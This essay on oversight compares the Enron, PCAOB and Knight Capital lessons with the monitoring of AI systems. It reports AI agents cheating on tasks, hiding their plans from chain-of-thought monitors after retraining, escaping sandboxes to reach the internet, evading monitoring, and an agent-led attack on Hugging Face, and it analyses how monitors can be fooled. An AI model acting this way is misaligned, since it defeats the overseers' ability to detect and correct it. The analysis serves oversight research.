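After a failure is exposed, somebody still has to change the oversight that let it happen, and legislators and companies often do so only when a scandal forces them to. The PCAOB, the inspectorate whose secret lists KPMG obtained, exists because of such a scandal.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in off-the-books partnerships and reported profits it had not made. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the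 firm had already collapsed.

Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed each other's work, an arrangement much like Hurwicz's circle of guards. The Act made the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) responsible for inspecting the auditors of listed companies.

It took more than Enron's bankruptcy to produce the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, traces its passage in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only that summer, after the telecoms company WorldCom turned out to have falsified its accounts too. Between June 2001 and June 2002, the share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28 to 20 percent. Romano adds that the collapse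 of Enron and Andersen politically weakened business and the accounting profession, the groups that would normally have argued over the details.

### Why reform follows crashes

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation*, the legal historian Stuart Banner found a similar sequence across three centuries. He reports that all English securities regulation of the 18th century, and every proposal for it, came right after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American law in 1792, after that year's crash, and Congress passed the federal securities acts soon after the crash of 1929. New technologies such as the telegraph and the telephone, which traders were among the first to use, led to no similar burst of regulation.

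The trend Banner describes has exceptions. He lists six periods of falling prices in England between 1720 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new rules around five of them. He argues that the English and American public has always distrusted speculators, but that while prices hold up, too many people oppose restrictions because they are making money. When prices fall, much of that opposition disappears. If he is right, a crash leads to reform mainly by reducing resistance to it, and reform can happen without anyone understanding what went wrong.

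Reform may also achieve less than its supporters hope. A working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute traced corporate scandals and regulation in 26 countries over more than 200 years. According to a summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, scandals lead to regulation, but the researchers found no evidence that regulation curbs later misconduct. New rules even predicted more fraud, partly because companies moved their activities to unregulated areas. However, regulators rely on written rules to identify and prosecute wrongdoing, according to the same summary, so new rules may increase the number of known frauds without increasing the number of frauds.

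### Hasty laws and fading ones

Romano thinks Congress legislates badly in a crisis. She examined four parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: independent audit committees, limits on the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, a ban on company loans to executives, and a duty on executives to certify the accounts. Research available in 2002 suggested that such rules would do little for investors, but Congress overlooked or ignored it. Campaigners had promoted some of the ideas for years and used Enron to get them into law. The Senate adopted the loan ban without debate. Romano would let companies opt out of the four rules. She also wants emergency laws to expire unless Congress renews them, through sunset clauses, so that it has to reconsider them in calmer times.

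Her criticism leaves out the PCAOB, which she treats separately. Others disputed even her criticism of the four rules. Brown (2006) conceded in *Criticizing the Critics* that the Act "suffered from uneven craftsmanship" but thought it appeared to have improved corporate governance. Nobody yet had definitive data on whether some of its provisions were worth their cost.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, worries more about what happens to crisis laws after they are enacted. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he accepts that such laws often have flaws, but says the flaws usually disappear quickly, along with much else in the laws. Investors are numerous and badly organised, while financial firms are few, rich and always interested in the rules. A crisis lets ambitious politicians organise the investors for a while. Once the crisis is over, regulators put the law into effect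 half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators cut back the text. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

Reforms can erode slowly or quickly. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) compares the American securities laws of the 1930s, which lasted largely untouched for about 50 years, with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Dodd-Frank began to weaken within a few years. Coffee thinks vivid villains help a law survive. No politician would propose repealing the rules on mutual funds just after a famous swindle, but few voters care exactly how much a large bank may borrow, and nearly everyone likes easy credit. He also noted that Europe had reversed far less of its own reform, perhaps because no single party can take control of the European Union.

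Enforcement can weaken while the law stays the same. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2018) reports that Canadian enforcement of securities law, judged by one leading regulator, rose after 2008 and then declined.

If Coffee is right, sunset clauses are risky, because they make laws expire after the public has lost interest, while lobbyists are still paying attention. Romano partly answers this in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* by combining sunset clauses with experiments, which would give regulators a way to measure and correct their mistakes. A review that starts from measured results is harder to win by lobbying alone.

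### The audit inspector in 2026

The PCAOB seems to have reached the downward part of Coffee's curve. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a $362.1 million budget for the PCAOB, 9.4 percent less than the year before. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that regulators must keep checking whether they benefit investors without burdening businesses excessively.

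Enforcement fell as well. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) reports 39 new SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58, and a 66 percent drop in financial penalties. Corso's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In November the SEC approved amendments to the PCAOB's quality-control standard. Inspectors found KPMG's deficiencies in 2013 by examining individual audits, but according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the PCAOB's chair wants inspectors to focus less on individual audit files and more on firms' own systems of control.

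In an exception to this retreat, the SEC is recruiting a new group to enforce the Sarbanes-Oxley Act against auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. The group is meant to pursue fundamental failures, such as an audit with no second reviewer, without second-guessing auditors' judgement.

The latest inspection results show how hard it is to tell whether audits have improved or oversight has weakened. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the figure fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post calculates that chance would produce the latest fall across the four firms about once in 14,000 times. The audits may have improved, the inspectors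 may have chosen easier ones, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the staff proposed. The post's author suspects that officials went easy on the firms but calls any explanation speculative because the process is confidential.

The difficulty is that

share of audits with reported deficiencies = share that are deficient × share of those that the inspectors report.

A fall from 20 to 8 percent in the share of audits that inspectors report as bad could mean that there are 60 percent fewer bad audits, or that there are just as many and inspectors report only 40 percent as many of them as before. Fewer alarms from a developer's AI monitor could likewise mean fewer faults or more missed ones. The developer can plant known faults and measure how many the monitor catches, but the PCAOB has no easy way to put fake audits into its inspectors' sample.

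### What a failure needs before people learn from it

Enron's collapse led to better oversight of auditors because of four features:

1. People could see that something had failed.
2. They could trace the failure to the overseers as well as the wrongdoers.
3. They survived it and could change the system.
4. The change removed a cause of the failure and not merely its signs.

A large bankruptcy was impossible to miss, and Andersen had signed the accounts. Other firms took over its clients. The PCAOB then replaced the friendly reviews between competitors. The fourth feature was only partly present. The Act put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, but companies still pay their own auditors.

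An AI chain may fail without an event like a bankruptcy to draw attention. Suppose an AI monitor approves a change that slightly weakens a safety test. The next model passes the test, and work continues as before. Managers who see no incidents may conclude that they can spend less on monitoring. Developers can counter this by searching old records, but they may miss a lot until something prompts them to look. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the attack on Hugging Face in July, and that by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

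Tracing a failure to the overseers should be easier when they are AI systems, because a developer can log every verdict and rerun an incident with a different monitor to see whether the outcome changes. This method can mislead when there are several monitors. Suppose an action is blocked only if two monitors both object, and both wrongly approve something dangerous. Replacing either one alone would not block the action, so each looks blameless when tested separately. The developer has to test combinations of replacements too, and ten monitors give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possibilities, counting single replacements. The fault may also lie with people, such as the OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the alert in June. Rerunning the models would not have revealed that mistake.

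Removing the cause is probably the hardest part. Developers usually respond to a model's misbehaviour by retraining it, which can teach it to hide the fault. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported penalising a model whenever a monitor found, in the model's written reasoning, a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its plans. OLMo, the small model in the peer-preservation replication, changed in a similar way.

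Retraining a model against a monitor can mislead the developer about how much the model still cheats. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 8 of them. After retraining, the monitor catches 1 and misses 6, up from 2. Detected cheating has fallen by almost 90 percent, but actual cheating has fallen by only 30 percent, from 10 tasks to 7. To find this out, the developer needs another test that was not used in the retraining and that the model does not recognise as a test. Such tests are becoming harder to build. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who warns that models are now so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching.

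### The response to the incidents of 2026

By early December 2026, the companies had changed more than the federal government had, though outsiders had confirmed few of the companies' changes. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. In the meantime, it had blocked its models' internet access during training and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

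These steps mostly limit what an agent can do if its overseers miss something. Blocking internet access does not address why agents tried to use it. In at least one earlier case, OpenAI's training had rewarded an agent for cheating, and a model that has learned to cheat may try other ways to do it.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal oversight system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October. If the patches work, they are among the clearest improvements to AI oversight that followed the incidents, along with the embedded evaluators and California's new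 laws.

The federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments that six technology companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls watch the models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks whether both work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs. This chain includes oversight of the overseers, but every layer belongs to the company or works for it, including the auditor, which the company hires. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, placed audit firms under an inspector they could neither choose nor dismiss.

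The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates.

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
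| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Banner's explanation helps show why the incidents produced an accord and not a law. The attack on Hugging Face caused a scandal but no crash, and few voters lost money because of it. Romano describes the reverse case. In October 1987, share prices fell further in one day than ever before, but no corporate scandal emerged at the same time, and Congress passed no major new regulation. Enron and WorldCom, by contrast, involved both losses and people to blame. She notes exceptions to the pattern, such as a 1921 law on grain trading that followed a farm crisis without any scandal.

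Federal policy may even have loosened after the incidents. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine the most advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction. Federal action could still follow. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives, which could reveal who ignored which warnings. A new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

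Some people who want better oversight would not have wanted a law written that autumn. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a post from earlier in 2026 in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes an argument close to Romano's. It argues that officials probably could not yet design good safety standards for AI and that a hurried attempt would probably make safety worse. Its greater concern is that nobody checks whether companies follow the safety plans they publish, which it compares to a law making Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Early drafts of the California and New York laws on advanced AI required audits, but legislators removed those clauses. The post says they were probably right to, because the drafts left open who would do the audits and who would assess the auditors. It favors private verifiers under federal oversight, which is closer to the PCAOB model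 than anything in the accord.

### One lesson for every copy

The main advantage claimed for AI chains is that they could learn from a failure far better than human institutions do. Congress took more than seven months after Enron's bankruptcy to pass a law, and thousands of auditors then had to change their habits. A developer can replay an incident, find what the monitor missed, test a correction and install it in every copy within days. The correction doesn't depend on continued public anger, so it may escape Coffee's cycle. But the developer, still under commercial pressure to save money, has to repeat the work for each new model and keep paying for monitoring.

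Replay works best for small, self-contained failures. To replay the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would need the saved states of about 1,200 agents that influenced each other, along with copies of another company's servers as they were in July. It could more easily replay one monitor's verdict on one file.

A fix also protects only the copies of a system that somebody updates. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version, so programs that used the old one stayed vulnerable for months. Other companies' AI systems, and models that people run on their own computers, could likewise keep a fault that one developer has fixed.

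After a scandal, a developer may hurriedly retrain every monitor and give them all the same new blind spot, much as Romano says Congress imposed ill-considered rules on every listed company. But the developer can easily run the experiments she recommends. It can install the correction in half of its monitors, test both halves on the same planted faults, and restore the old version if the new one does worse.

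Fast learning is no help if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to apply the lesson, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Let n be the number of hidden faults in a chain, m the number of incidents each one causes before the developer removes it, and q the chance that any one incident is beyond recovery. If the incidents are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − q)^(n × m).

With 50 faults, three incidents for each and a q of 1 percent, the chance of survival is about 22 percent. If replay lets the developer remove every fault after one incident, the chance rises to about 61 percent. To raise it further, the developer would have to find faults in testing, because learning from incidents requires each fault to cause at least one. If q is only 0.01 percent, the chance of survival is above 98 percent even with three incidents per fault, and replay mainly spares the developer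 repeat incidents.

So the disagreement is largely about q, which looks low for current systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that today's AIs don't game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and their developer could still switch them off. But Mallen also said that test results reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings, and they reveal even less about models that nobody has built yet. If q rises as models become more capable, the same hidden fault does much less harm when it surfaces in a weak system than in a strong one. Developers therefore have a reason to search for silent failures before they build the next model, even when no scandal forces them to.

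## Speed: oversight that depends on a slow adversary

Most human oversight comes some time after the conduct it examines. An inspector visits once a year, an appeal takes months and an investigation can take years. These delays are tolerable if wrongdoers do limited damage in the meantime and have much the same skills when the overseer arrives. But an AI system may act so fast that the damage is done before anyone responds, and its developers may have made it far more capable since somebody last tested it.

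### Inspection by the calendar

The U.S. Code requires the PCAOB to inspect an audit firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 issuers (roughly, companies with publicly traded securities), and at least every three years otherwise. The PCAOB can change these intervals by rule and carry out special inspections at any time. Its *Basics of Inspections* explains that an inspection is not designed to find every deficiency or to cover every part of the selected audits.

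A firm that starts cutting corners can therefore escape notice for a long time. Let T be the interval between inspections and p the chance that any one inspection catches the problem. If the firm starts at a random moment, the average time until an inspection catches it is

T × (1/p − ½).

With p at one half, that is 18 months for a large firm and four and a half years for a small one. The procedure after the inspection adds time. The firm can respond to a draft report, and it has 30 days to ask the SEC to review findings it still disputes in the final report. If inspectors criticise its quality controls, it has 12 months to satisfy the PCAOB before the criticism can become public.

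Auditing can tolerate such delays. Listed companies publish audited accounts once a year, so a careless auditor can spoil only a limited number between inspections, and the workpapers stay on file. The KPMG conspirators had to wait a year for each new list. Appeals and investigations also rely on slowness. An appeal is useful if somebody can still undo the harm or pay for it, and an investigation is useful if the evidence and the culprit are still there.

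### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When a system acts faster than people respond, a simple measure of the problem is

harm before response = r × d,

where r is the rate of harm and d is the delay between the start of the harm and the moment somebody stops it.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to a fault introduced in 2005, when Knight moved a piece of code in its order-routing software and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders set off the broken function. The router did not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, over four million in total for 212 customer orders.

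If the loss had built up steadily at $10 million a minute, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Knight instead acquired several billion dollars of unwanted positions and only later learned what they would cost, but every extra minute of trading could add to those positions.

Before those 45 minutes began, one of Knight's own systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. The firm also lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious technical incident. So the delay came mostly from working out what was wrong and what to do about it, and a faster detector alone might not have helped.

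A very crude check would have caught Knight's error. The SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Four million orders left the router and 212 entered it, a ratio of nearly 19,000 to one, and a program can detect that without analyzing the code.

### How stock markets adapted

Market regulators had dealt with fast trading for years before Knight's loss. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges took about a year to introduce rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. By mid-June the SEC had approved automatic five-minute pauses in trading the shares of the largest companies when a price moved 10 percent within five minutes. From April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands,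 which block trades outside a set range.

Automatic halts work quickly because people decide beforehand what will trigger them. But these halts respond to prices, while Knight's fault would have shown up first in the number of orders. The SEC had already adopted a rule for that problem, the market access rule, in 2010. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary, the rule requires controls on erroneous and duplicate orders and on orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. A working limit on capital would have capped Knight's exposure however long its staff took to respond, but Knight had not connected the account that received the faulty trades to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed them and checked that they worked as intended, without asking what would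 happen if the router malfunctioned.

The regulators took far longer to build a full record of what trading machines do. The consolidated audit trail collects orders and trades from across the American share and options markets, so that investigators can reconstruct events that involve several exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) sets out its history:

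| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| SEC proposes the rule | 26 May 2010 |
| SEC adopts it | July 2012 |
| SEC approves the industry's plan for the system | November 2016 |
| Industry reports that the system is complete | 15 July 2024 |

The SEC adopted the rule two weeks before Knight's loss, so the audit trail was not a response to it. By the time the system was complete, trading had grown beyond what the plan expected, which was about 14.6 trillion records a year. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The first budget for 2025 was $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of the annual cost. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC still considers the audit trail necessary but thinks that its 29 owners have made it difficult to run.

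Even the finished system produces its final records too late to stop a loss in progress. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), another law firm's summary, reports that the final linked records are due at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after a trade, though regulators can ask for an interim version earlier.

Regulators could therefore act within weeks when a simple limit was enough, but needed 14 years when many firms had to agree on a shared record. AI developers can copy the simple limits, for example by capping how much an agent may spend, how many computers it may reach or how many files it may change before a person has to approve more.

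Automatic halts are harder to copy for AI agents, because trades pass through a limited number of exchanges and brokers, while an agent can act through the systems of any company it can reach. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that an automatic shutdown needs triggers that people can specify in advance, which is often impossible for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. Developers could instead return a system to an earlier state, but that may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to supply a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state.

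### Fourteen days' warning at OpenAI

No one has published a loss per minute for the July attack on Hugging Face, so only the delay can be measured well. The 27 June alert at OpenAI came 14 days before the attack began, and the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after it began. Like Knight, OpenAI had a warning in time. If its staff had stopped the test then, this attack would probably have done no harm, however fast the agents were.

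The record that Hugging Face rebuilt contained more than 17,000 events, or roughly 240 an hour over three full days. A defender who shut the agents out after one hour would have faced a small fraction of the attack. But the number of events is a poor measure of harm, because stealing one important credential can matter more than thousands of failed attempts.

The rate of harm can also rise while people are deciding what to do, as it might when agents recruit other agents. If the rate starts at r₀ and doubles every τ minutes, the harm after a delay of d is

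r₀ × τ × (2^(d/τ) − 1)/ln 2.

If Knight's losses had started at $10 million a minute and doubled every ten minutes, the firm would have lost about $3.1 billion in 45 minutes. Halving the delay would have reduced this to about $540 million, a cut of more than 80 percent. A fast response therefore prevents much more of the damage when a problem spreads than when it continues at a steady rate.

### What changes between two inspections

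An audit firm's staff may get somewhat better at hiding bad work in a year. AI systems can change much more in that time. METR measures their progress by a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, which is a doubling about every 3.7 months.

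METR put the horizon's doubling time at 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months, so a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth in a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 5,000-fold |
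| Four months | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |

The right-hand column is arithmetic, not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last three years. But even at the slowest rate, a yearly inspector would face a very different system each time. At a doubling time of four months, a developer would have to test every five or six weeks to keep growth between tests below 25 percent.

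The measurements have become less certain as models have improved. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Taking the full 20 percent off Opus 4.5's value alone would lengthen the doubling time in the example above from 3.7 to 4.3 months, so this correction matters little. A bigger problem is that METR has too few long tasks. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

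Task length is also only a rough sign of how well a model could evade oversight. A model may need many hours of skilled work to build a program but only a moment to weaken one line of a safety test. Evasion depends on things that task length doesn't capture, such as whether the model knows how its monitor works and whether it has a reason to hide something. Succeeding half the time is a good result on METR's tests but a poor one for a saboteur, who would be caught the other half. In Engels and colleagues' games, stronger models were no better at hiding faults in code. When a system's task horizon grows eightfold, last year's tests may no longer cover what it can do, but this doesn't mean it has become eight times as skilled at deception.

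Existing AI law has a similar weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before they put a system on the market. Companies must update some of these documents, but periodic updates can still miss how an agent behaves once it has new tools and tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that regulators should instead continuously monitor how agents behave in use. The consolidated audit trail suggests that this could take a long time to set up if many companies have to share one system. Monitoring would also need staff, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 in late 2025 for all its work.

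### When the overseer is fast too

One reply is that AI overseers are as fast as the systems they watch, so a monitor can examine each action before it takes effect. If it blocks a harmful action in time, d is zero and the rate of harm no longer matters. AI can also speed up investigation, as it did when Hugging Face's agents reconstructed the July attack in hours.

This reply is right about faults that the monitor recognises and has the authority to block. If the monitor has to refer them to an amplified overseer, the work slows to human speed. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, the monitor flags one in 1,000, and a person needs five minutes to judge each flag. Judging the flags takes about 83 hours of work a day, enough for ten or eleven people. If the agents become ten times as active, the company needs more than 100 people, unless the monitor flags a smaller share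 of actions or the reviewers judge each flag less carefully.

The company also has to decide what the agents do while they wait. If they pause, the delay slows the work but causes no harm. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this kind of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. If the agents carry on, harm builds up until someone reviews the flag.

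Replacing a human overseer with an AI removes the queue, but the AI's own mistakes can then go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a monitor wrongly clears ten harmful actions a day, and people find the fault the next time they test it. With yearly tests, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the monitor clears about 1,800 harmful actions in that time. With weekly tests, it clears about 35. The faster the chain runs without people, the more often somebody has to check the overseer itself.

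Developers can let a machine stop an agent at once but allow only a person to restart it. Stopping is usually the urgent decision, and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken approval. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues' system can tighten its own limits but needs a person to loosen them. The arrangement fails if false alarms are so common that people restart agents out of habit. People can also restart too soon after a real alarm. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after OpenAI resumed its tests.

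### Courts, regulators and new overseers

Some steps in oversight stay slow even if AI does most of the monitoring. Knight settled with the SEC 14 months after its 45 minutes of trading, and the $12 million penalty was about what it had lost in little more than a minute. The last KPMG conviction was overturned eight years after Wada read out the 2016 list. Regulators can take even longer to decide how to inspect. In July 2010, Congress gave the PCAOB power to set up inspections for the auditors of brokers and dealers. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) records that it proposed a permanent programme on 19 November 2026.

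Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly and only after the event. How much the delay matters depends on whom the court is judging. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the company will probably still exist when the case ends, so it can pay a penalty and change how it works. The models involved may be out of use by then, and a ruling about their safeguards may have little relevance to their replacements.

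Developers face a more frequent delay when they must revalidate an overseer after the models change. A new model may be able to deceive the existing monitor, and a replacement monitor may have undiscovered faults. Software can run thousands of tests overnight, but people still have to devise realistic faults, investigate odd results and decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Careful human checking can be slow. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* appeared in April 2026, when the model under review was already a year old. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by nearly 70 percent in three months. A larger team could finish sooner, but it would need funding for each review.

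A safety margin can give evaluators more time. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. Suppose that danger begins at four times the threshold and that the ability doubles every four months. If a model tests just under the threshold, its successors would become dangerous in about eight months. With a doubling time of 89 days, that would take only about six months.

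The reviewers doubted that a safety case would stay valid for a predictable period. Developers deliberately improve some abilities that could undermine the safety case, such as a model's awareness of its situation, because those abilities also make the product more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A developer could then withdraw an overseer when the evidence changed, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

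A change of setting can also make earlier tests out of date. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run an office vending machine. The agent lost money at first. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The AI supervisor had seemed to work among Anthropic's staff, but it did not prevent these losses among journalists.

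Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the old overseer in place while they test the new one, which could raise alarms but not clear anything on its own. Running both costs more and delays some work, and if both miss the same new trick, a person will still need to find it.
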